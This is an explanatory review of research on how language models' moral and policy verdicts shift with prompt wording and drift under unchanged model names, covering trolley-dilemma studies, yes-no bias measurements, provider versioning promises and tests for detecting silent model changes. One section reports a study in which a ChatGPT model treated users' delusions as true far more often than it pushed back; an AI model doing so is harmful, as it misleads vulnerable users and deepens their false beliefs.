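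Comparing GPT-4o with o1-mini also can't show that better reasoning caused the difference, because the models differ in other ways too. That explanation also fits poorly with results from GPT-4, which predates OpenAI's reasoning models. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim put trolley-type dilemmas to several OpenAI models and describe GPT-4 as "outright utilitarian". It essentially ignored their instruction to decide on deontological grounds. GPT-3.5 often refused to decide. If GPT-4 was utilitarian and GPT-4o was divided, OpenAI's models did not simply become more utilitarian as they became more capable.

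### Four wordings of the same question

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with four models. He used the same GPT-4o snapshot and added GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that also answers without a reasoning stage. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used o3-mini, its closest successor, and the larger reasoning model o3 instead.

On March 5, 2026, he sent each model the original prompts 1,000 times per dilemma. The broad pattern was the same as before: the reasoning models said yes more often than GPT-4o on both dilemmas. On March 14 he sent each model 100 requests in each of four wordings:

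- the original wording;
- a version that asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", in case the models favoured whichever option came first;
- a version that described the situation in full instead of naming the dilemma;
- a version that asked whether it is morally permissible to pull the lever or push the man, instead of "Should I".

The table gives the share of yes answers on March 14.

| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed order | Described | "Permissible" |
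|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

With the original wording, o3-mini said yes to the trolley problem 86 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did. When the prompt described the situation, the two models said yes equally often. The choice of prompt therefore determined whether the models appeared to have a large moral disagreement or none.

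GPT-4o-mini also contradicts the theory, since it has no reasoning stage but answered "yes" every time to the original trolley prompt. But that answer may not be a moral verdict, because Himmelreich reports that the model also answered "yes" to a version of the question that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

### How refusals passed for a moral view

In the original wording, GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever in 14 of the 100 requests, said no in 17, discussed the dilemma without choosing in 48 and refused in 21. Its low yes rate therefore came mostly from evasions and refusals, not from opposition to pulling the lever. Himmelreich concludes that all four models share a utilitarian default on the trolley problem, which GPT-4o's evasions and refusals had hidden. He attributes these responses to the phrase "Should I", which makes the question a request for personal advice and may trigger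 safety training.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Fewer than half of the 31 clear answers were yes, but nearly all of them should have been if evasions and refusals had merely hidden a consistent yes. The original wording must therefore have affected the verdicts as well as how often GPT-4o gave one. The words "Should I" can't be the whole cause either, because the described version changed only the opening of the prompt and still asked for advice, yet GPT-4o answered yes every time. Either change was enough to get a yes, so the mixed results seem to come from asking for advice about a dilemma that the prompt names but doesn't describe.

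Asking whether an act is permissible is also different from asking whether someone should do it. A person can think that pulling the lever is permissible without thinking that anyone has to. The difference hardly matters for GPT-4o on the trolley problem, because it gave the same answer when the prompt described the scene and asked the stronger "should" question. It might explain GPT-4o-mini's answers on the footbridge, where the model called pushing the man permissible 92% of the time but never recommended it when the prompt described the scene.

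The change in wording from "should" to "permissible" can't explain the reasoning models' answers. When the prompt described the footbridge, 43% of o3's answers were that the user should push the man. When the prompt only named the dilemma, 9% were that pushing him is permissible. Anything a person should do is also permissible, so if o3 were consistent, it would answer yes to the second question at least as often as to the first. The description itself must have changed o3's verdict.

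### What is left of the footbridge result

GPT-4o never answered yes to the footbridge dilemma, and 97–100% of its replies were a clear no in every wording. Few other verdicts in these experiments were as consistent. The two reasoning models answered yes at least occasionally in each wording, which matches the direction of the original finding, but the size of the difference depended almost entirely on the wording. The gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o was 71 points with the description and 2 points with the original prompt, which could easily be chance in 100 requests.

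Refusals explain much of the variation. With the original wording, o3-mini refused 86% of the time, answered no 12% of the time and answered yes 2% of the time. Excluding the refusals would leave 14 answers, 12 of them no, and make o3-mini look firmly opposed to pushing. With the description, it never refused and answered yes 71% of the time. The few answers o3-mini gives under one wording are therefore a poor guide to how it would answer if it never refused.

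Reversing the order of "Yes or No" also turned many refusals into verdicts, but in the opposite direction. For o3-mini, refusals fell from 86% to 52% and "No" answers rose from 12% to 46%. For o3, refusals fell from 55% to 28% and "No" answers rose from 40% to 66%. Neither model's share of "Yes" answers changed by more than one percentage point. Fewer refusals can therefore accompany more utilitarian answers under one wording and more deontological answers under another, so there is no general rule for predicting what verdict a model would give if it didn't refuse.

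In the footbridge dilemma, o3-mini and o3 are more willing than GPT-4o to endorse pushing the man, at least when the prompt describes the scene. This does not establish a broader shift toward utilitarianism. Himmelreich cites research by Guy Kahane and others that questions whether people who say yes in such dilemmas do so out of impartial concern for everyone's good. Himmelreich's prompts also forced a choice, and the models may respond differently when a user asks for open-ended advice.

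### The same snapshot on March 5 and March 14

Himmelreich also found by accident that the same GPT-4o snapshot's rate of yes answers to the original trolley prompt differed between two days. The rate was 30.3% in 1,000 requests on March 5 and 14% in 100 requests on March 14. OpenAI returned the same model identifier with every reply on both days, and the rates were stable within each session. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand such comparisons.

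The results also differed from those of the first experiment, in which Pfeffer and colleagues got 41.5% "yes" from the same snapshot and prompt in the second half of 2024. The table compares the three results. The shares of "no" and "no verdict" for March 5 are estimates, based on the assumption that the lower end of Himmelreich's range for replies without a clear answer, 49%, is the figure for that day.

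| When GPT-4o answered | Yes | No | No verdict | Yes among clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% | 57% |
| March 5, 2026 | 30.3% | about 21% | about 49% | about 59% |
| March 14, 2026 | 14% | 17% | 69% | 45% |

The fall from 30.3% to 14% is strong evidence that GPT-4o's behaviour changed, but weak evidence that its verdicts did. The model evidently became less likely to give a verdict. Among clear answers, the share of "yes" hardly moved between 2024 and March 5. It fell from about 59% to 45% over the next nine days, but the second sample had only 31 clear answers, so chance could easily account for the drop.

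Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters, though he can't rule out other changes to the serving layer. A stricter filter on violent content would probably affect the footbridge dilemma too, but GPT-4o became less evasive there. It gave a clear no 89% of the time in 2024 and at least 97% on March 14, 2026. The comparison is rough, because Himmelreich had to reconstruct how the earlier researchers sorted the replies, but it is some evidence against a general tightening of the filters.

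OpenAI's API also returns a code called a system fingerprint, which identifies the configuration that served a request and can change when the weights do not. Himmelreich didn't record it, so he can't tell whether his two sessions ran on the same configuration. Two sessions also can't show when the change happened or whether it was permanent. OpenAI could have been running two configurations side by side all along, with each session reaching a different one. The shift in GPT-4o was about 16 points, while Kaplan, using his own set of questions, found differences of up to about 3 points between server instances running the same open-weight model.

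The results for all four wordings date from March 14, and GPT-4o's 14% and 100% came from the same snapshot, so the shift doesn't undermine the comparison of wordings. However, it weakens comparisons between models tested at different times, even when each has a dated identifier. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) and *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) also report changes under fixed identifiers.

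### Fifty-two models and a self-driving car

Two dilemmas are a narrow basis for judging how a model's moral verdicts change. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) tested 52 models on far more cases, though the models are now old. The cases came from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The groups differ, for example, in number, age and sex, in whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and in whether they are obeying the law. The models included snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023 to April 2024 and the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o.

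The study measured each preference by its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For obeying the law, this is

P(spared | obeying the law) − P(spared | breaking the law)

averaged over the other features of the groups. It runs from −1 to 1. If one group always obeys the law and the other always breaks it, an AMCE of 0.7 means that the model spares the law-abiding group 85% of the time, and 0 means that it spares each group half the time.

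Updates affected the model families differently. GPT-4's preferences stayed stable across its snapshots. GPT-3.5's preference for law-abiding people, which had decided most cases, fell from 0.7 to about 0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed its preference between passengers and pedestrians after an update.

GPT-4's stable results here don't contradict the sudden drop in its response rate to opinion polls in June 2023, because an AMCE is calculated only from replies that pick a group.

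*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that the GPT-4o family was also fairly uniform, except for GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini. Most of its models scored 0.8 for favouring law-abiding people (human respondents scored 0.4) and 0.9 for favouring people over pets (humans scored 0.6). On the number of lives, the family scored 0.7, close to the human value.

The exception of o1-mini matters for the supposed utilitarian turn because Pfeffer and colleagues had chosen that model to represent newer ones. Its preference for the larger group was close to 1, so it almost always saved more lives whatever else was at stake. The full o1 model also reasons before it answers, but it followed the GPT-4o pattern. The near-total weight on numbers was therefore specific to o1-mini and not a general effect of reasoning. Model size may explain the difference, according to the study.

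### Moral values across generations

M. Z. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026), which Kaplan cites, looks for long-run trends in moral values across the released versions of 14 models. Like other comparisons of releases, it misses changes that happen between them, such as the change in GPT-4o's behaviour in March 2026.

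Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested models on 116 short moral scenarios based on moral foundations theory. This theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, explains moral judgments by a handful of basic concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each developer, more capable models differed more from a nationally representative sample of people. The Moral Machine results for GPT-4o look similar, since several of its preferences were stronger than those of both people and the GPT-4 family. But a difference in capability isn't always a change over time, because developers often sell small and large models at the same time.

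*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values expressed by GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more tightly clustered with successive releases, most of all from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Post-training narrowed the cluster further and moved its centre in different directions for different models. Newer models may therefore seem to hold stronger moral views partly because their answers vary less. Similarly, o3-mini always answered yes to the trolley problem, while GPT-4o gave mixed replies. When the prompt described the scene, however, both models answered yes every time.

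### Kohlberg's stages in August 2025

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into stages, from avoiding punishment, through following social rules and the law, to applying universal principles. In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) compared Claude 4 with Claude 4.1 and ChatGPT 4o with ChatGPT 5 using the second version of the Defining Issues Test, which is based on this theory. The test presents five stories. In one, a father considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. For each story, the respondent says what the character should do, rates 12 considerations by importance and ranks the top four.

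Each chatbot took the whole test ten times in the last week of August 2025. The main score is the percentage of chosen considerations that belong to the highest, "postconventional" level, which covers individual rights and universal principles. This score fell from 63.0 for Claude 4 to 57.6 for Claude 4.1, and rose from 59.4 for ChatGPT 4o to 63.8 for ChatGPT 5. The standard deviation between runs was below 3 points for every chatbot, so random variation is unlikely to explain either change.

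The two updates moved the score in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newer models reason at steadily higher moral stages. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent alignment adjustments held Claude 4.1 back, while better architecture and more training data helped ChatGPT 5, but their test can't check either explanation.

ChatGPT 5 chose the fewest considerations of personal interest, the lowest of the three levels measured. In the paper's table of averages, it scored 14.8, compared with 20.6 for Claude 4 and 22.4 for Claude 4.1. The statement in the paper's text that ChatGPT 5 scored significantly higher than both Claude versions is therefore wrong.

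In every run, all four chatbots fell into the same one of seven broad types, the one with a clear preference for postconventional considerations. Han and Chua don't report what the chatbots decided in the five stories, so Claude 4.1 may have told the father to steal the food as often as Claude 4 did and only ranked the reasons differently.

The scores were repeatable across ten runs of the same five stories, but those runs don't show whether the scores would stay the same if the stories were reworded. The changes between versions were about 4 and 5 points. In the footbridge dilemma, describing the scene instead of naming it changed o3's share of yes answers by 38 percentage points, with no change of version. The scales differ, but without a second wording we can't tell whether Claude 4.1 gives less weight to universal principles or only responds differently to the phrasing of this test.

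## Different answers under an unchanged model name

Asking a moral question in only one wording can't separate a model's view from its reaction to the phrasing. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, by Haonan Huang of Princeton, measures the two separately, and applies the same kind of measurement to answers that one Claude model gave seven weeks apart. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas. Different reasoning settings brought the total to 23 configurations, and he sent about 1.35 million requests, each in a new conversation. The dilemmas include choices such as sacrificing someone for the greater good, redistributing money or helping a person to die. In each one, the option with the better overall result breaks a moral rule.

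### Stance, word, position and verdict

The footbridge dilemma can serve as an example. Under Huang's method, one prompt would end "Do you APPROVE pushing the man? Answer ONLY with yes or no." A second prompt would be identical except for the word OPPOSE. A consistent model that answers yes to one question answers no to the other. If a is the share of yes answers to the first question and o the share of yes answers to the second, then

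stance = a − o

bias = a + o − 1

In a hypothetical example, a model says yes 20% of the time when asked whether it approves of pushing the man, and 30% of the time when asked whether it opposes pushing him. Its stance is −0.1, slightly against pushing, and its bias is −0.5 because it tends to say no to both questions. A researcher who asked only the first question would get 80% no and think the model was firmly against pushing, while one who asked only the second would get 70% no and think it was firmly in favor.

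This bias could come from the word "no" or from its position as the last option in the prompt, so Huang also asked for "no or yes". If the bias is −0.5 with "yes" first and −0.3 with "no" first, the average, −0.4, is the pull toward the word "no". Half the difference, −0.1, is the pull toward the last option.

A model might also tend to answer yes regardless of how that answer is worded. To measure this, Huang had models reply with letters. In half of these prompts A stood for yes and B for no, and in the other half the reverse. A model is biased toward yes if it consistently chooses the letter for yes, both when asked whether it approves of something and when asked whether it opposes it.

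The table shows some of the results. Reasoning was switched off for every model except Opus 5. Positive numbers mean a pull toward "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict.

| Model | Total yes–no bias | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
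| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 said yes less than 5% of the time across the two questions, whereas a consistent model would say yes half the time. That estimate uses only 43% of the planned sets of answers, because each of the other sets had at least one reply that Huang's program couldn't read as a yes or a no.

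Luna looks almost unbiased on yes–no questions, but when it answered in letters, it chose the letter for the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time. This result also depends on phrasing. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.13, which chance could explain.

Huang also measured stance without yes–no questions. He had models rate how acceptable each course of action was and, in a separate test, say in their own words what they would do. In the typical configuration, the two measures correlated at 0.87 across dilemmas. A model can therefore have a fairly stable moral stance and still give contradictory answers to yes–no questions about it.

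### Claude Sonnet 4.6 from June to August 2026

A supplement to Huang's paper compares matched answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August, 768 trials in all. The model's identifier, claude-sonnet-4-6, contains no date, but according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* it refers to a single fixed snapshot. Huang used the same effort setting in both months and ran all the trials through the same command-line program, which added the same text, apart from dates and version numbers, to every prompt.

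With reasoning switched off, the effect of option order on Sonnet 4.6's answers fell by about half between the two months, from −0.176 to −0.091. The yes–no bias on the same questions was −0.273 in both months. Huang reports no change in the model's moral stance, so the result is not evidence that it came to favour different acts.

The size of the fall is uncertain because it comes from only 11 groups of matched questions, although two larger comparisons gave similar reductions of 41% to 48%. The unchanged yes–no bias is a little puzzling, because Huang defines it to include a position effect, so a weaker order effect should have reduced it. Perhaps the pull toward the word "no" grew by the same amount. Or perhaps the two measures of order picked up different things, since Huang notes that the one he tracked over time is not identical to the position component in the table. In either case,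 anyone who tracked only the total bias would have found no drift.

A weaker order effect can still change verdicts. Someone who always asks for "yes or no" in that order may get more yes answers in August than in June, even though the model's stance is the same. This is verdict drift by the definition used here, but it isn't a change of moral view.

Sonnet 4.6 also began to refuse to rate two dilemmas involving a vet between the two collections. In late July, it refused 471 to 479 of 480 requests to rate these dilemmas when reasoning was off or at low effort, but none when it had a reasoning allowance of 8,000 tokens. A new safety filter that treats the settings differently could explain this pattern, but Huang's data aren't enough to identify the cause.

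The largest change was in how often the model reasoned before replying. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 59% of repeated requests in June and in none in August. Huang had to request maximum effort to get the reasoning back, and the model then reasoned every time and wrote about 80% as much as in June. Neither setting reproduced June's mixture of replies with and without reasoning, so a researcher could not have repeated the June experiment in August, even though the model name was the same.

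### How often repeated answers agreed

Huang also sent identical prompts to three other models on two occasions, which helps show how much variation in answers to expect when little else has changed.

| Model | Time between requests | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% |

Luna's lower figure is probably run-to-run noise. If a model gave its usual answer 92% of the time, its answers would differ between runs as often as Luna's did, even with no drift. Luna's average stance across the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Drift should also have lowered agreement over a longer gap, but agreement was 85.7% after about two weeks and 82.5% after about three days. The three-day figure comes from only 126 answers, so the difference means little.

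These comparisons show that whether a model's identifier is fixed or an alias is a poor guide to how much its answers will change. Huang queried Haiku 4.5 by its short name, which Anthropic classes as an alias, and got nearly the same answers four weeks later. Sonnet 4.6 had a fixed identifier, yet its answers changed in several ways. The comparisons are not a null test for Sonnet 4.6, because they cover other models and shorter periods.

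### An alias whose behaviour reversed

An alias can also change far more than Sonnet 4.6 did. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT's models treat users who show signs of delusion or believe in conspiracies. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 conversations, each with 20 replies from the model under test. Graders looked for four harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They scored the strength of each from 1 to 3.

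Co-author Sam Paech had run these 14 conversations in mid-August 2025 for his own benchmark. The team repeated them in early October under the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed.

Each round had only 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A change in the test is also unlikely to explain it. The team repeated the conversations with chatgpt-4o-latest too, and it behaved about the same in both months. A change in how Kimi K2 played the user, or in how the grading model scored replies, would probably have affected both models.

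Programmers used the name gpt-5-chat-latest to access ChatGPT's GPT-5 Instant model, which OpenAI retrained on October 3 to respond better to people in distress. The update could explain much of the reversal if Kirgis and colleagues ran the October conversations after that date, but they say only that they ran them in early October.

OpenAI can redirect this name to an updated version, as Kaplan points out, so the reversal broke no promise. But because of the reversal, nobody could repeat the August test. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company for a dated snapshot of the model so that its behaviour "won't change out from under published results".

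### What providers promise

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, and to release any updated version under a new one. The promise doesn't cover the short aliases for models older than the 4.6 generation. It also doesn't cover the serving layer, which includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for choosing each piece of text). Anthropic says updates to these parts occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". It tells developers who notice unexpected differences that such an update is the most likely cause, but doesn't promise to announce these updates.

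Huang found no announcement of the changes in Sonnet 4.6, and argues that a drop from reasoning in 59% of requests to none is more than a minor difference. Whether Anthropic kept its promise depends on whether the rule for when the model reasons is part of the model's configuration, which should not have changed, or part of the serving layer, which Anthropic was free to change. Outsiders can't see how the company separates the two.

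OpenAI makes a similar promise about snapshots, but in less clear terms. In *Model comparison pages*, another thread on the company's forum, a developer quotes the promise that snapshots lock a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". The developer calls this untrue and accuses OpenAI of changing versioned models overnight without notice. One complaint is weak evidence, but Himmelreich's measurements of GPT-4o, taken nine days apart under a dated identifier, also differed. OpenAI tells programmers to expect behaviour to change when they move from one snapshot to another.

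OpenAI also uses the word "snapshot" for names that can be switched to a different model. Its *Changelog* for August 6, 2026 announces an update to the "chat-latest snapshot", which points to the latest model, and its *Deprecations* page lists gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest as model snapshots. A researcher who relies on that word could mistake an alias for a fixed version.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

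When a model has open weights, an outsider can test whether a company that offers it is really running it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, and measures how similar the replies are. Let S be the average similarity between two replies from the service, R the average similarity between two replies from the reference copy, and C the average similarity between one reply from each. The test uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

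S + R − 2C

If both samples come from the same model, replies are as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is about zero. If similarity is 1 for two identical verdicts and 0 for two different ones, the result is 2(p − q)², where p and q are the shares of yes answers in the two samples. This is twice the extra disagreement that verdict drift causes. Gao and colleagues compared the text of the replies instead, so a change in wording counts even if the verdict stays the same.

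With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% across the kinds of alteration they tried, so it would miss a typical alteration almost a quarter of the time. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

Providers can save money by serving a smaller model, or a copy that stores its weights less precisely, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains. A dishonest provider could also recognize test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The paper's test is harder to spot because it uses ordinary user prompts and needs only one reply to each. The tester generates many replies to the same prompt with a reference copy of the genuine model and ranks the service's reply among them.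 If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts an excess of high or low ranks indicates a different model.

Answers under the same model name can change even if the provider hasn't swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites experiments in which different serving software changed the output of the same weights at the same settings. Its own test estimates the service's temperature, then checks whether the replies fall outside the range that legitimate settings would produce. This reduces false alarms, but it requires deciding which settings count as legitimate.

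### Testing a closed model

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.6 Luna, so they can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses this problem with a test that assumes the model's parameters are the same at both times and looks for evidence against that assumption. A positive result could come from retraining, lower precision or a new system prompt.

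Testers can easily log the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI's API returns. If the code changes, they know that OpenAI changed something in the configuration, but not whether the change affected any verdict. An unchanged code is weaker evidence that the configuration stayed the same, because OpenAI issues the code and outsiders can't check what it covers. Researchers also use "fingerprint" for quirks in a model's output that help to identify it, and *API-TAIL* cites work showing that these can be faked.

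The most informative check for moral verdicts is to keep asking a fixed set of anchor questions. Huang recommends that anyone who combines data from different dates repeat some of the earlier questions and report how much the answers changed. His results also suggest including dilemmas where the model is close to undecided, because the biases he measured are largest there and nearly disappear where the model is firmly decided. A set of only clear cases would have missed most of a change like the one in Sonnet 4.6's order effect. Close cases need many repetitions, however, and must be asked with both orders of the options and with both "approve" and "oppose".

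Huang collected answers to one form of question at a time, so a difference between two dates in his main data could be due to the change of form. He therefore couldn't properly check for drift within configurations, 13 of which took a week or more to collect. He advises mixing the forms across dates. He also advises sending requests directly to the API, because other software adds its own text. By default, the Claude command-line program he examined put 17,766 characters of programming instructions before each moral dilemma.

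Even a well-designed test can't prove that a service still runs the same model. Finding no difference only means that any change was too small for the test to detect, or affected topics that the questions didn't cover. For example, a company could retrain a model to answer questions about euthanasia differently, and a tester whose prompts were about history and programming might not notice.

Results from the API may also not apply to the chat product. OpenAI offered chatgpt-4o-latest so that programmers could test its latest improvements for chat. But when Kirgis and colleagues held the same conversations through the API and on the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website.

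## Thirty days of policy judgments from consumer chatbots

Most people use chatbots through a website or an app, where they can't choose a snapshot or see what text the company adds to their prompt. Vasilyev, an independent researcher, tested five chatbot configurations through these interfaces, asking each to score the same government policies twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The configurations were Mistral's Vibe in Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 at High effort, and Claude Opus 5 at both High and Max effort.

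One prompt listed 40 actions by US presidents from Barack Obama to Donald Trump's second term, such as the Affordable Care Act and the 2025 tariffs. The other listed 15 hypothetical reforms, such as enlarging the House of Representatives to about 690 seats. Vasilyev put each prompt into a new temporary chat. The 600 replies contain 16,500 judgments, each with a score, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a short explanation.

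### The scale and the drift measure

The score for a presidential action is a whole number from −5 to +5. It estimates the action's net effect on the flourishing of the US population over the following 50 years. A 5 in either direction means roughly 250,000 lives or more, a permanent change of about 2% in national income, or a change to a core institution that constrains later policy. A 3 means 10,000 to 50,000 lives or 0.3–1% of income. A 0 means that the action has no material long-run effect or that its good and bad effects cancel out.

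The scale for rating reforms runs from 1 to 5, with no negative scores, because Vasilyev picked reforms meant to be beneficial. A chatbot that came to see a reform as harmful could only give it a 1, the same score as for a small benefit.

When a chatbot refused to give scores or broke the required format, Vasilyev repeated the request in a new chat. The data therefore contain no refusals and would not show whether a chatbot refused more often in October than in September.

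To measure drift, Vasilyev takes all pairs of days that are d days apart and averages the absolute difference

|score on day t + d − score on day t|

over both runs of each day. Suppose a chatbot scores an action +3 twice on Monday, then +2 and +1 on Thursday. The four differences are 1, 2, 1 and 2, so the drift over three days is 1.5 points. For d = 0, he compares the two runs of the same day. Monday's runs differ by 0 and Thursday's by 1, which gives run-to-run noise of 0.5.

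The drift figure includes this noise, so it is more useful to look at how much the figure rises as the days get further apart. That rise can be much smaller than the change in the average score. When an action's scores move between two neighbouring values, the rise equals the square of the shift in the average, as it does for yes-or-no answers.

### Why the order of the items matters

Vasilyev shuffled the items every day but kept the same order for both of a day's runs, so only runs on the same day received identical prompts. For every configuration, the average difference between action scores was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between runs on consecutive days than between runs on the same day.

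One more day of news can hardly change the assessment of a law from 2010, so Vasilyev attributes most of this jump to the new order. He acknowledges that his design can't fully separate the effect of the order from that of the passing day. A second run in a different order would have helped separate them. Without one, the fairest baseline for drift is the difference between consecutive days, because it already includes the effect of reordering.

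The jump also suggests that each score depended slightly on the rest of the list, even though the prompt told the chatbots to judge every action independently. How far an item moved in the list made little difference.

### The evidence for stability

For every configuration except Mistral's, action scores drifted only 0.06 to 0.14 points more over 25 days than over one day. The drift in reform scores rose by less or not at all. If every action's scores had moved equally between two neighbouring values, a rise of 0.14 would correspond to a shift of about 0.37 points, which is still small on a scale from −5 to +5.

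The Gemini, Sonnet and two Opus configurations each drifted 0.46 to 0.62 points over 25 days. Different models' scores on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so switching models changed a score more than waiting nearly a month did. The two Opus configurations, which use the same model, differed by only 0.38 points.

The chatbots also rarely disagreed about whether an action was good or bad. Scores from two different configurations on the same day had opposite signs in 4.3% of pairs and differed by more than one point in 12%. Gemini's own scores from the same day had opposite signs in almost 4% of pairs, Mistral's in 2.3% and the Claude configurations' in less than 1%. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second.

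The chatbots' reasons were fairly consistent too. Vasilyev used one chatbot's comments on an action to search for another's comments on the same action. The average precision was 0.80 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.025. These scores are partly due to words that any comment on the topic would contain, such as "vaccine".

Opposite signs were uncommon partly because Vasilyev asked for the most consequential actions, and most of those got scores well away from zero. Scores for the closest calls were much less stable. Across all configurations and days, 54% of scores for the Biden administration's expanded parole and asylum admissions were positive, 29% were negative and 17% were zero. Scores for Trump's reshaping of the federal judiciary ranged from −5 to +5.

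### Sonnet 5 and its knowledge cutoff

Vasilyev identified three changes in the services after the fact. For Sonnet 5 and Mistral, he chose which days to compare based on something other than the scores, so those tests are more trustworthy than the one for Opus 5.

Every day Vasilyev asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff, the date up to which a model has reliable knowledge. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, which matches Anthropic's page on the model, *Claude Sonnet 5*. On six days between September 18 and 24 it answered the end of August. On September 28 it gave both answers at different times of day, so he left that day out.

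On the six "August" days, Sonnet's comments averaged 82.5 characters, compared with 71.0 on the "January" days. It gave the reforms a lower average score (3.41 compared with 3.67) and rated them as less contested among experts. It gave a zero to 4.6% of the presidential actions, compared with 2.1%. The size of its action scores and its confidence in them did not differ significantly.

Vasilyev checked whether chance could explain this by testing all 475,020 ways of choosing six of the 29 days. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 gave as large a difference in comment length or contestedness, and about 4 in 10,000 did for the reform scores. About 1 in 50 did for the zeros, which is weak evidence because he compared several measures.

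This test treats the days as interchangeable, but the six fell within a single week, so a temporary change with another cause could also look significant. The best evidence against that is from September 22, when Sonnet reported January again and its comment length and contestedness ratings returned to their usual levels. All three reversed the next day.

Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on June 30, so the original weights can't contain knowledge from August. Vasilyev suggests a different model or configuration ran under the same name on those days. It was not Sonnet 5.5, which reported a cutoff of June 2026 when it appeared on September 28.

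The August answer doesn't prove that the weights were different, because Claude may get its cutoff date from the system prompt. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic states the date in Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt, and the published prompt for Opus 5 also contains one. If Sonnet's does too, Anthropic could have changed the answer by editing one line. That edit alone would hardly explain the longer comments and lower scores, but a broader rewrite of the prompt might.

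### Mistral's new interface

On September 27, Vasilyev's Mistral account showed "Temporary chat" where it had offered an incognito mode. The separate Think option disappeared the next day. Mistral was merging two parts of its product, Chat and Work, and had moved his account to the new version.

He compared the 14 days before September 27 with the 16 days from then on. Mistral's average action score, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence in the scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92. Its average comment on an action grew from about 31 to 90 characters. On every day from September 27 on, both confidence and comment length were outside the range of the earlier days, so there is little doubt that the system changed.

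The old Think mode ran on Mistral's Magistral reasoning models. Mistral's *Vibe*, the product's documentation page, describes a switch between fast replies and "deeper, agentic workflows" but doesn't name the model behind it. Mistral said when it introduced Mistral Medium 3.5 that Work mode ran on that model, so Medium 3.5 may have replaced Magistral. The company could also have changed the system prompt and tools at the same time, and there is no way to tell from the scores which of these changes affected them.

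Mistral moved individual and small-team accounts first and gave large organizations six months to switch. Two customers who asked Mistral's chatbot the same question on the same day in October could therefore have got answers from different systems.

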